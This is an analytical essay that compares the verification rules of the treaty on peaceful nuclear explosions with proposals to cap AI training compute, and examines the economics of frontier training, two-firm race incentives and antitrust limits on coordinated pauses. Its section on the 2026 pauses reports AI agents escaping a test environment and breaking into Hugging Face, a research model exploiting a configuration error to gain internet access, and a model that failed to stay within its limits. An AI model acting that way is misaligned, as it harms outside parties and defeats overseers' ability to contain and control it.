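A group is two or more explosions no more than five seconds apart, at sites that can be linked by straight lines of up to 40 kilometres each. The rule allowed for long rows of craters, such as a canal would need. But explosions that happen almost together are hard to tell apart with distant seismometers, and one illegally large explosion might be hidden among the others. The other side therefore had to be able to measure each one.

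The *Protocol to the Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* set out what each government had to tell the other and when it had to admit observers. The requirements depended on the total planned yield, and each row in the table adds to the ones above it.

| Total planned yield | What the other side was entitled to |
|---|---|
| Any size | Purpose, place, date, yield and rock type in advance, and the results within 90 days afterwards |
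| Above 50 kilotons | The number, yields, depths and positions of the explosives |
| Above 75 kilotons | Detailed geology of the site |
| Above 100 kilotons | A description of the project's facilities, and observers if both sides thought them appropriate for confirming the yield |
| Above 150 kilotons (groups only) | Observers in every case, with equipment to measure each explosion |
| Above 500 kilotons (groups only) | A local network of seismometers |

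The observers could check that the site fitted its stated purpose, examine rock from the hole and watch the crew lower the explosive and seal it in. Their rights did not include looking inside the explosive, because that would have revealed the design of what was effectively a nuclear weapon. The two governments also didn't trust each other with the measuring equipment. If the observers brought their own, they had to deliver two identical sets in sealed containers. The host chose which set the observers would use and could keep the other for up to 30 days. The host's staff took all the photographs of the site and the work, using instant cameras supplied by the observers.

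Governments could give shorter notice in an emergency that required immediate action, which would presumably have included a burning gas well. They could then fire up to 100 kilotons after giving full information only 30 days before loading the explosive, instead of the usual 90 or 180.

These rules would have brought observers to very few real projects. Nordyke writes that the vast majority of Soviet explosives were between 2 and 20 kilotons, far below the threshold for observers. According to NTI's *PNE Treaty*, the two governments adopted a stricter protocol in 1990 that gave a right to on-site inspection above 35 kilotons. Most of the Soviet explosions would have been below that threshold too.

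This was less of a weakness than it seems because both kinds of explosion had the same limit. A government gained very little by disguising a 20-kiloton weapon test as a civilian project when it could legally fire the weapon at its own test site. Disguise was worthwhile only above 150 kilotons, where the rules required observers. Because the limits had to match to keep disguise from being useful, neither government could end the companion treaty while the limit on weapon tests remained in force.

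No observer ever watched a peaceful explosion under the treaty. It came into force in December 1990, and by then both programmes had ended.

### China's demand in 1996

A total ban on weapon tests is much harder to combine with an exemption for peaceful explosions. Once every weapon test is illegal, a civilian explosion of any size can give the state that conducts it weapons information that no other state can legally get. A government that wanted to check an old warhead or develop a new one would have a strong reason to propose a civilian project, such as digging a canal, as cover for the test.

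China asked for an exemption for peaceful explosions during the negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in Geneva, although it had no known civilian programme. The two countries that had run large programmes had already given them up. The Soviet Union was the last to do so, in 1989, when Mikhail Gorbachev suspended all nuclear testing. China dropped its demand in June 1996, about three months before the treaty opened for signature, and accepted a ban that the parties could review later.

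Article I of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The wording is almost identical to that of the 1963 treaty, but the ban now applies everywhere, including underground. Article VIII contains a concession to China. Ten years after the treaty comes into force, its members are to hold a review conference, and any member can ask the conference to consider allowing underground nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes.

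The conference would have to agree to the request by consensus, so a single objection could stop it. The members would then have to draft an amendment to "preclude any military benefits" of the explosions, and a single vote against the amendment would defeat it. The condition about military benefits may be impossible to meet, because even if observers made sure that nobody took measurements, the owner would still learn that the device had exploded. The treaty also isn't in force, so the ten-year wait for the conference hasn't started.

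Article VIII required the other states to concede almost nothing, and it let China say that it had not permanently given up peaceful explosions. A country with a real industry to protect would probably have demanded more.

### Did the civilian question matter much?

Governments may have argued mainly about verification and military advantage, with peaceful explosions a side issue all along. The records from 1963 support this. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* says that leaving out underground tests made agreement possible because it removed the need for on-site inspections, which worried the Kremlin. Britain had no plans for peaceful explosions, and Hailsham called the question "somewhat academic" for his country. Gromyko told the other negotiators that the main difficulty in the talks was his proposal for a non-aggression pact, which had nothing to do with explosions.

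Kennedy also had to satisfy his generals. Arms Control Wonk's *Negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty* quotes notes by Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the AEC, in which General Taylor asks for another study of whether even an atmospheric ban was to America's advantage. Kennedy spoke to each of the Joint Chiefs individually before meeting them as a group. The treaty still allowed underground weapon tests and, according to an earlier National Security Archive briefing book, made them routine.

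The next attempt at a total ban, under President Carter, provides the best evidence that peaceful explosions were not the main obstacle. The Soviet Union at first wanted to keep them, but in November 1977 Leonid Brezhnev offered to suspend them as part of an agreement. The talks still dragged on and failed, which the National Security Archive blames on the Pentagon's doubts and the pressures of the Cold War.

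The question of peaceful explosions probably never decided whether there would be a treaty, but it affected what the treaties said and how long they took to write. In 1963 it gave Harriman something to trade. In the 1970s it left a loophole in the limit on weapon tests. Closing that loophole took almost two years and required the Soviet Union to accept in principle the foreign observers it had resisted in 1963. The question was partly one of verification, because a government that permits some nuclear explosions needs a way to check what they are for.

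The loss of interest in peaceful explosions also made the 1996 ban easier, though the end of the Cold War surely mattered more. If the American gas wells had been profitable, gas companies would have been buying nuclear explosives for hundreds of wells. A total ban would then have meant ending that trade or allowing a steady stream of explosions that nobody could distinguish from weapon tests. China had no such companies when it gave up its exemption. The test bans offer little help to supporters of a compute cap on this point, because none of them required governments to shut down a civilian use that was already making money.

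## Do large training runs pay for themselves?

Unlike the nuclear gas wells, AI companies have customers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). But large sales don't show that a training run was profitable, because the model may have cost more to develop and run.

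### From research to income

A model costs money at several stages. Researchers first prepare training data and test ideas in smaller runs, many of which fail. The firm then trains the model it will release in a final run, followed by post-training. It then sells inference, either by subscription or by the amount of text the model reads and writes. Every answer uses computing power, so the firm keeps only part of the price.

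Revenue is what customers pay. Gross profit is revenue minus the cost of serving those customers, and gross margin is gross profit as a share of revenue. Operating profit also subtracts salaries, marketing and research, including research on models not yet on sale. A company can therefore have fast-growing revenue, a healthy gross margin and a large operating loss at once.

Suppose a firm spends $5 billion developing a model and sells $1 billion of inference a month at a gross margin of 50%. It earns $500 million a month after serving costs, so it recovers the development cost in ten months. If a rival releases a better model after six months and the customers leave, the firm has recovered only $3 billion. Customers don't all leave at once, but if half of them stayed for another four months, the firm would recover another $1 billion and still be $1 billion short.

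The margin matters as much as the length of the lead. The same model would take almost 17 months to recover its cost at a 30% margin but just under six months at 85%, in which case the rival would arrive too late to cause a loss.

Annual accounts can also make a profitable model look like a failure. A model that costs $1 billion to train one year and earns $2 billion in gross profit the next has paid for itself twice over. But if the firm spends $5 billion on the model's successor that second year, the firm reports a $3 billion loss. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, have both defended their companies' finances with roughly this argument.

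### GPT-5's four months

In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) tested that defence on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. They work at Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry and discloses commercial relationships with both companies. They couldn't separate GPT-5's sales from those of OpenAI's other products, so they counted all of the company's sales during the four months when GPT-5 was its flagship.

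Revenue for that period was about $6 billion. Inference cost about $4 billion, which left a gross profit of about $2 billion and a margin of about 30%. After salaries for the staff who ran the products, marketing and administration, the central estimate was a loss of 5% of revenue, with a plausible range from a 30% loss to a 10% profit. That estimate excludes research costs and the share of revenue, reportedly about 20%, that OpenAI owed Microsoft.

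Sevilla and colleagues put the cost of development at about $5 billion, the amount OpenAI spent on research in the four months before GPT-5's release. On that estimate, GPT-5 recovered around two-fifths of its cost. It earned roughly half a billion dollars a month, the same as the imaginary model above, with higher sales and a lower margin. It too would have needed about ten months to recover its cost, but it had only four. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

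One model isn't enough to show how long a lead usually lasts, and Sevilla and colleagues expect that later models can stay relevant for longer. Their estimate of the development cost also depends partly on which research they count. GPT-5 drew on research from before those four months, and some of the work done during them will have helped later models. The method also overstates the income due to GPT-5, because many people would have kept paying for ChatGPT if it had still run on an older model.

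OpenAI's margin is thin largely because of its free users. Sevilla and colleagues cite a press report that the company spent more than $8 billion on inference in 2025, of which about $4.5 billion went to serving paying users. Revenue was about $13.1 billion, so the margin on paying users alone was about 66%. Serving free users is an investment, rather than just a cost of doing business, only if they eventually bring in money. OpenAI began showing them advertisements in February 2026, and by August it expected about $1 billion a year from advertising, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). That would cover perhaps a quarter of what the free users cost in 2025.

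### What counts as the cost of a run

The final training run is a small part of the cost of developing a model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went on the final runs for released models, including post-training. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Epoch AI calculated this share by estimating the training cost of each published model and comparing the total with press reports of OpenAI's spending.

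Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they listed in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 22.6% and 12.3% of that spending, respectively, with wide error bars. The final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher, because experiments tend to leave chips idle for more of the time.

OpenAI spent roughly another $2.4 billion on inference and hosting in 2024. Together, the estimates put final training runs at about 7% of its computing bill, other research at about 60%, and serving customers at about a third.

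Anthropic's more recent spending also went more on research than on serving customers. Its computing and infrastructure bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that at most 27% of this went on serving paying customers, up to 7% on free access, and at least 66% on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic does not disclose how much of the research share went on final training runs.

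Whether a run pays for itself therefore depends on which costs are counted. If the final run still took a tenth of the spending, as in 2024, it cost about $500 million of GPT-5's $5 billion, and OpenAI's gross profit covered that in a month. The whole research effort did not pay for itself while GPT-5 was the flagship. A firm that has already paid for its experiments has a strong reason to go ahead with the final run, even if the project will lose money overall, because it can't recover that money by stopping. A firm deciding whether to start the next research programme has to count the cost of both the experiments and the final run.

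Rivals also benefit from the leader's spending on experiments. A follower that can see what worked at the frontier can skip many of the failures, and some followers learn directly from the leader's model. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. MiniMax's high share of spending on final runs is consistent with followers skipping experiments, but Z.ai's much lower share isn't, and Denain and Wu don't think three companies are enough to settle the question. Where copying works, it leaves the leader less time to earn its money back.

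### The accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's finances are now better documented than OpenAI's. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for a share sale, on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November. OpenAI has postponed its listing until next year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. American rules require an outside auditor to check the annual accounts in a prospectus, but not the figures for part of a year, so Anthropic's 2026 results are best treated as the company's own unaudited figures.

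*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, reports that the writer Ed Zitron published OpenAI's leaked audited accounts for 2025 and that the *Financial Times* verified them. The best evidence for 2026 is a set of documents that OpenAI gave its investors. *The Wall Street Journal* saw the documents, and Jin describes them in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*.

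| Company and period | Revenue | Operating result | Standing of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion loss | Audited, in the prospectus |
| Anthropic, January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | about $1.7 billion loss | Company-stated |
| Anthropic, April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $974 million profit | Company-stated |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $567 million loss | Company-stated, in the amended prospectus |
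| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | $20.92 billion loss | Audited, but leaked |
| OpenAI, April to June 2026 | about $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion loss (adjusted) | Company documents seen by the press |
| OpenAI, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | $10.9 billion loss (adjusted) | Company documents seen by the press |

(Anthropic's first-quarter loss and OpenAI's second-quarter revenue are arithmetic from the other published figures.)

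Anthropic made its first operating profit in the spring of 2026 and went back to a small loss in the summer, so reports that it had become profitable were true for only one quarter. OpenAI was still spending more than twice its revenue.

The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is probably wider than the table suggests. OpenAI's 2026 losses are "adjusted", which usually means that a company has left out some costs, such as paying staff in shares. Anthropic's adjusted profit for the summer was 11% of revenue, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

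The news also reported a much more alarming number, Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but hardly any of that was money spent. The company had borrowed by issuing convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares. When the shares become more valuable, so do the notes, and accounting rules require the company to record the increase as a loss. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* puts this charge at $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of the year.

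Cash is a better guide to whether a firm can keep going. In the same half-year, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used, and its capital expenditure was only $482 million because it rents most of its computing power. Tully (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that this left a cash surplus of about $3.45 billion. OpenAI is still private and doesn't have to publish a cash-flow statement, but a firm losing over $10 billion a quarter on its operations must be using a great deal of cash.

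Run rates deserve more suspicion than any of these figures. Landymore writes that in October OpenAI gave its annualised revenue as about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Multiplying its actual summer revenue by four to annualise it gives $40 billion. A fast-growing company's run rate can reasonably be higher than that, because its latest month is its best, but a figure that changes by $20 billion in a month is of little use for judging what a model earns.

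The models Anthropic was selling in early 2026 probably paid for themselves. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic kept 12 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. A year later it kept 85 cents, by Tom's Hardware's estimate, or about 81 cents if the cost of serving free users is included. Partner fees and marketing reduced that to 66 cents, which left about $10.7 billion over six months. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in all of 2025. The $10.7 billion is nearly as much as Anthropic spent on everything that year, excluding a $1.5 billion legal settlement.

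The match is approximate, because some of the research behind those models took place in early 2026 and the $4.1 billion excludes researchers' pay. But the surplus is large enough that it would remain even if the estimate were off by a fair amount. Anthropic still made an operating loss for the half-year because it was already spending more on its next models. The pattern Altman and Amodei describe therefore fits Anthropic in 2026 much better than it fits GPT-5.

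Anthropic may not keep such a margin. It told investors that demand had exceeded its supply of computing power and that new capacity might arrive before the revenue to pay for it. It has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals alone will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. At its summer rate, Anthropic's revenue would be $68 billion a year.

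Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* concludes that annual revenue will have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. Much of today's revenue could also disappear quickly. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that five customers provide about a quarter of it, and that many customers can cut their spending at any time.

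### Does a better model bring in more money?

Anthropic's revenue grew roughly tenfold each year, from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, while the Claude models improved. The two are very likely related, because companies now pay Anthropic mainly for writing software and doing office work, and they would pay much less for a model that did either badly.

That still doesn't establish how much any single run was worth, because Anthropic made other changes over the same years. It concentrated early on coding, which Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* credits with attracting its business customers. It also rented far more computing power, and a company with more demand than it can serve will sell more whenever it adds chips, even if the model stays the same. If we fit a line to revenue and capability, we wrongly attribute the effects of all these changes to the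 new model.

A training run is worth the difference between a firm's revenue with the new model and the firm's revenue without it. Nobody observes the revenue without it, which depends on what rivals do. A firm that skips a run may keep most of its customers if no rival improves, but may lose them if a rival releases a much better model. In that case, the run would have been worth far more than the extra sales it would have generated.

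Anthropic's revenue in the summer of 2026 suggests that customers care about relative quality. It grew by about 147% between the first and second quarters and by 47% between the second and third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals' in practical use. Users disliked several versions of its Opus model, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If he is right, part of the revenue from a training run is business taken from competitors, which affects how much firms would lose if they all stopped together.

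But the evidence for this is fairly thin. Mowshowitz mentions other possible causes, including the data-retention terms of Anthropic's Fable model and a seasonal dip in use. Understanding AI suggests that demand for Anthropic's products may be approaching saturation. OpenAI's revenue grew by roughly 50% that summer, hardly faster than Anthropic's, and OpenAI had cut the prices of its latest models to win customers. Better models and lower prices can both raise sales, and the quarterly totals don't separate the two effects.

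### Who pays for a run

Taxpayers funded nuclear tests, so weapons laboratories depended on their governments to keep renewing their budgets. Nobody expected a warhead test to earn the money back. The nuclear explosions in Colorado gas wells were an exception. Companies paid part of the cost, and their fading interest helped end the explosions without a treaty.

Private money plays a far larger part in AI training. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 and another $107.3 billion in November, when it sold shares to the public and to a group of technology companies. Several of its investors are also its suppliers. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to put in up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's computing services. Google has committed up to $40 billion and is due to receive about $114.5 billion. This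 gives the suppliers a reason to keep funding their customer, but if AI sales disappoint, they lose money on both their shares and their contracts.

OpenAI currently depends on investors more than Anthropic does. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion in hand, so it has spent little of its investors' money. At the rate of its summer losses, OpenAI would lose about $44 billion in a year. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Customers' payments don't yet cover that spending, so lenders or shareholders have to.

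Investors have already become more cautious. In early October people were discussing a $2 trillion valuation for Anthropic, but the company sold its shares at a price that implied about $1.5 trillion. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index had fallen more than 11% since early October, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Even so, Anthropic sold more shares than it had planned, and the price rose 17% on the first day.

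If investors lost confidence, training would be an obvious place for a firm to save. Running existing models for paying customers brings in cash immediately, while a new model costs money for months before it earns any. A firm short of funds could keep running those models and postpone the next one, which is roughly what a compute cap would require.

Contracts would delay this. Tully lists Anthropic's main computing deals, worth $630 billion in total, and reports that the company can't cancel about 70% of them by value. It has to pay for that capacity whether or not it uses it, so cancelling a training run would save little at first. A drop in customer demand would even free chips for training. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX is easier to leave, on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

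A slump would also slow firms with large losses more than firms with large reserves, which could continue training. A government that wanted training to continue for military reasons could fund it directly, as governments did with nuclear tests.

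## What would a limit on training cost the leading firms?

A firm that stops training while its rivals continue will lose customers to their newer models. If all the leading firms stop together, none loses customers that way, and each saves the cost of training. Stopping together therefore costs a firm less than stopping alone, and in some conditions it leaves the firm richer.

### A model with two firms

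Suppose two firms each earn 30 a year from the models they already sell, after paying to serve their customers. Training the next model costs 20. A firm that trains one earns an extra g from work that nobody would have paid an AI model to do before. It also takes 20 from the other firm if that firm hasn't trained a new model. If both firms train, each keeps its existing customers.

| | New demand (g) of 5 | New demand (g) of 30 |
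|---|---|---|
| Both firms train | 15 each | 40 each |
| Both firms hold back | 30 each | 30 each |
| Only one firm trains | 35 for that firm, 10 for its rival | 60 for that firm, 10 for its rival |

When g is 5, a firm whose rival holds back earns 35 by training and 30 by holding back. If the rival trains, the firm earns 15 by training and 10 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm earns more by training whatever its rival does, so both train and earn 15 each, although they would earn 30 each if both held back.

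When g is 30, each firm again does better by training, whether or not its rival trains. But now both end up with 40, and each would get 10 less if both stopped.

Each firm keeps 30 if both hold back from training. If both train, neither takes business from the other, and each is left with 30 − 20 + g, where 20 is the cost of training and g is the new demand it creates. Joint restraint therefore raises profit only if g is below 20.

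The 20 that a lone trainer takes from its rival doesn't appear in that rule, but it explains why firms might train even when they would all prefer that none did. Without that transfer, a firm would train only when g was above 20, and firms wouldn't need an agreement to avoid wasting money.

Firms race whether they would gain or lose from a joint halt, and in either case each can truthfully say that stopping alone would hurt it too much. An executive's complaints about competitive pressure are therefore not evidence of how a joint halt would affect the company.

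### Which case fits 2026?

Sales at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that new demand was large. The two companies together took in about $18 billion from April to June 2026 and about $27 billion from July to September, and each grew by roughly half. If new models had mainly moved customers from one company to the other, one of them should have stopped growing. They may have taken some business from Google and smaller rivals, but that probably doesn't explain the whole $9 billion increase.

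Some of this growth, though, would have happened even under a joint halt, because customers were still finding uses for existing models and Anthropic was short of computing power, so that part should not be counted in g.

A rough calculation from Anthropic's accounts leaves it uncertain whether a joint halt to training would have raised or lowered the company's profit. Its quarterly revenue rose by about $12 billion between the first and third quarters. If it kept 66 cents of each extra dollar after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, as it did in the first half of the year, the growth was worth about $8 billion a quarter, or $16 billion over six months. Research and overheads cost about $11 billion in the first half of the year. Assuming that this spending produced the models behind the growth and that those models stay competitive for six months, a joint halt would have raised profit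 only if new models were responsible for less than about 70% of the growth. That share could easily be higher or lower.

OpenAI would more probably have gained from a joint halt. Its quarterly revenue rose by about $3.3 billion over the summer, but its operating loss was $10.9 billion, much of it presumably from research. The halt would have cut its costs immediately, while customers kept paying for its existing models. The firms in the two-firm model are identical, but in practice a company with thin margins and heavy research spending has more to gain from a joint halt than one with high margins.

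An existing model doesn't go on earning 30 for ever, because prices fall. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* for 2025 found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Much of that fall came from newer and smaller models that did the same work more cheaply. A joint halt on all training would slow the fall, but it would also leave the leading firms selling similar products for longer, and such firms tend to compete on price. OpenAI had already cut prices in 2026 to win customers.

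### What the two-firm model leaves out

When g is 5, each firm earns 30 under joint restraint instead of 15. Restraint leaves the firms worse off once each loses more than 15 to price cuts or to competitors outside the agreement. That could happen fairly quickly if an important competitor refused to join.

Google was one such competitor in the autumn of 2026. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's critical commentary *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Chinese developers are also competitors, and many of them publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes these models as closing the gap with the leading American ones. Customers who can run a free model of almost the same quality have little reason to pay for an old one.

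Computing contracts reduce what a firm saves by stopping training. Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of its main computing deals by value. If 70% of the training cost in the model were also unavoidable, each firm would still have to pay 14 of the 20 after it stopped. If the firms stopped together, each would then earn 16, barely more than the 15 from training. A firm that stopped alone would lose 4. It could use the spare chips to serve customers, but this would help much less if its customers were leaving than if it had more demand than it could meet.

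Firms would still owe interest on their debt under a limit on training, and lenders who expected a better model next year might refuse to renew their loans or charge higher rates.

A halt to training can raise a company's profit and still leave its shareholders worse off. Anthropic sold its shares at a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, around 22 times its annualised summer revenue. Investors pay that much because they expect better models to bring far larger sales. If a halt added $10 billion to a year's profit but lowered the company's value by 10%, shareholders would be about $140 billion worse off. OpenAI, which still plans to sell shares to the public, has a similar reason to avoid looking as if it has stopped growing.

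Some investors own parts of several rivals, which slightly weakens the incentive to race. According to *The "Safety" Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. Google competes with Anthropic but has also invested in it, so it recovers part of what it loses when one of its customers switches to Claude.

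Under a limit on training, researchers who want to build the next frontier model may move to a firm that still trains one. But a firm with a reputation for caution may keep staff who would leave a faster one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many of the company's recruits chose it because of some responsible practice, and an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September with a public warning about AI's dangers.

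### What the firms said about slowing down

In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It warned that a company pausing alone would change who was in front without giving society time to deliberate. A firm in either version of the two-firm model might say this, but Anthropic was at least publicly offering to stop developing its most lucrative products.

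More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" in July. They urged the American government to back an international framework that could slow AI development, citing "intense competitive pressure" against slowing unilaterally. The signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, Axios reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped to shape the wording.

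A 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no company paused. The 2026 petition carried more weight because its signatories built the models and would bear some of the cost. But they signed as employees and didn't commit their companies to anything.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) took up the petition's phrase. It proposed that companies give independent evaluators lasting access to their work, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek wider coordination, including with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training, and he thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability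 could greatly reduce the danger.

He also claimed that a coordinated strategy would give developers this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is plausible if "advantage" means a firm's position relative to its rivals, because the leader stays in front if every firm slows equally. But all the firms could still earn less, as they do in the model when g is 30.

Amodei's commercial claim is also much more likely to hold if the slowdown includes China. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months, which is shorter than the year or two he hopes to gain. If only companies in democratic countries slowed down, Chinese developers might catch up before the slowdown ended, though copying a leader is easier than overtaking one, and Amodei also wants to keep restricting China's access to chips.

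### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI was the first leading firm to stop some of its training that summer. In July, a swarm of its AI agents, models that act on their own over many steps, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. The pause lasted two weeks and covered the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, a kind of post-training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also attributed the pause to early evidence that its coming Astra model might cross the company's own danger threshold for hacking ability.

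In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its own defences, and they found several ways out. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

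*The Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within the limits it had been given. Holding back a model at this stage is expensive because the firm has already paid for the training but gets none of the sales. The loss was probably temporary, since OpenAI had released a newer version by late November, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196*, and presumably reused some of the work.

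Anthropic's delay is a better test of unilateral restraint, because the company postponed pretraining, the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start from November to January and may extend the delay if its security isn't good enough by then. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

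Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI's release history supports his view. It replaced GPT-5 with an updated version, GPT-5.1, after only about three months, and six weeks is more than two-fifths of that. But Anthropic's smaller research projects continued, which should make up for some of the lost time.

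These episodes show that a leading firm can survive a short pause. OpenAI's revenue rose by about half in the quarter that contained its August pause and nearly all of its September pause. That revenue came from models it had already trained. The cost of a pause appears months later, when the next model arrives late, and OpenAI has not shown how far its September pause set it back.

The pauses are also a poor guide to what a compute cap lasting years would cost. They lasted days or weeks, and the firms spent the time on repairs they would have had to make anyway, since a company can't safely sell a model that breaks into other people's computers. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, similarly argued that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because customers won't buy a dangerous product. If he is right, the pauses were partly ordinary quality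 control rather than restraint.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz only partly agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and at other times has had little choice.

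### Why firms may not simply agree to stop

American law may forbid the leading firms from agreeing to limit training, even if joint restraint would cost them much less than unilateral restraint. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn some agreements as illegal per se, without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output usually fall into this category.

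*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that in a coordinated pause, rival firms would be agreeing to halt work on new products and keep them off the market, which a court could treat as a limit on output. Even under the rule of reason, safety might not be an acceptable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case about an engineers' association that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public.

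The legal risk depends on how the firms design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. If each firm decides for itself, under public pressure alone, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract to pause carries the most risk. Separate contracts between each firm and a shared auditor would be easier to defend, although one firm's failed test would still stop another firm's work. Felstead notes that a pause needs firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties to hold, and that a plaintiff could use each of these as evidence of an illegal agreement.

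The two-firm model suggests why courts are so suspicious. When g is 5, stopping together doubles each firm's profit while customers lose the new AI model, which looks just like a cartel. When g is 30, the firms lose money by stopping, so a safety motive is easier to believe. A joint pause would therefore look most like collusion when it costs the firms least.

Other lawyers are less worried. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* cites David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and favour competition. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies chose the wrong words. They could have talked about developing safety procedures together, with slower releases as a result. But the same article also describes a European case in which carmakers who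 had worked together on cleaner exhaust technology paid about $1 billion in fines for agreeing not to go beyond the legal requirements.

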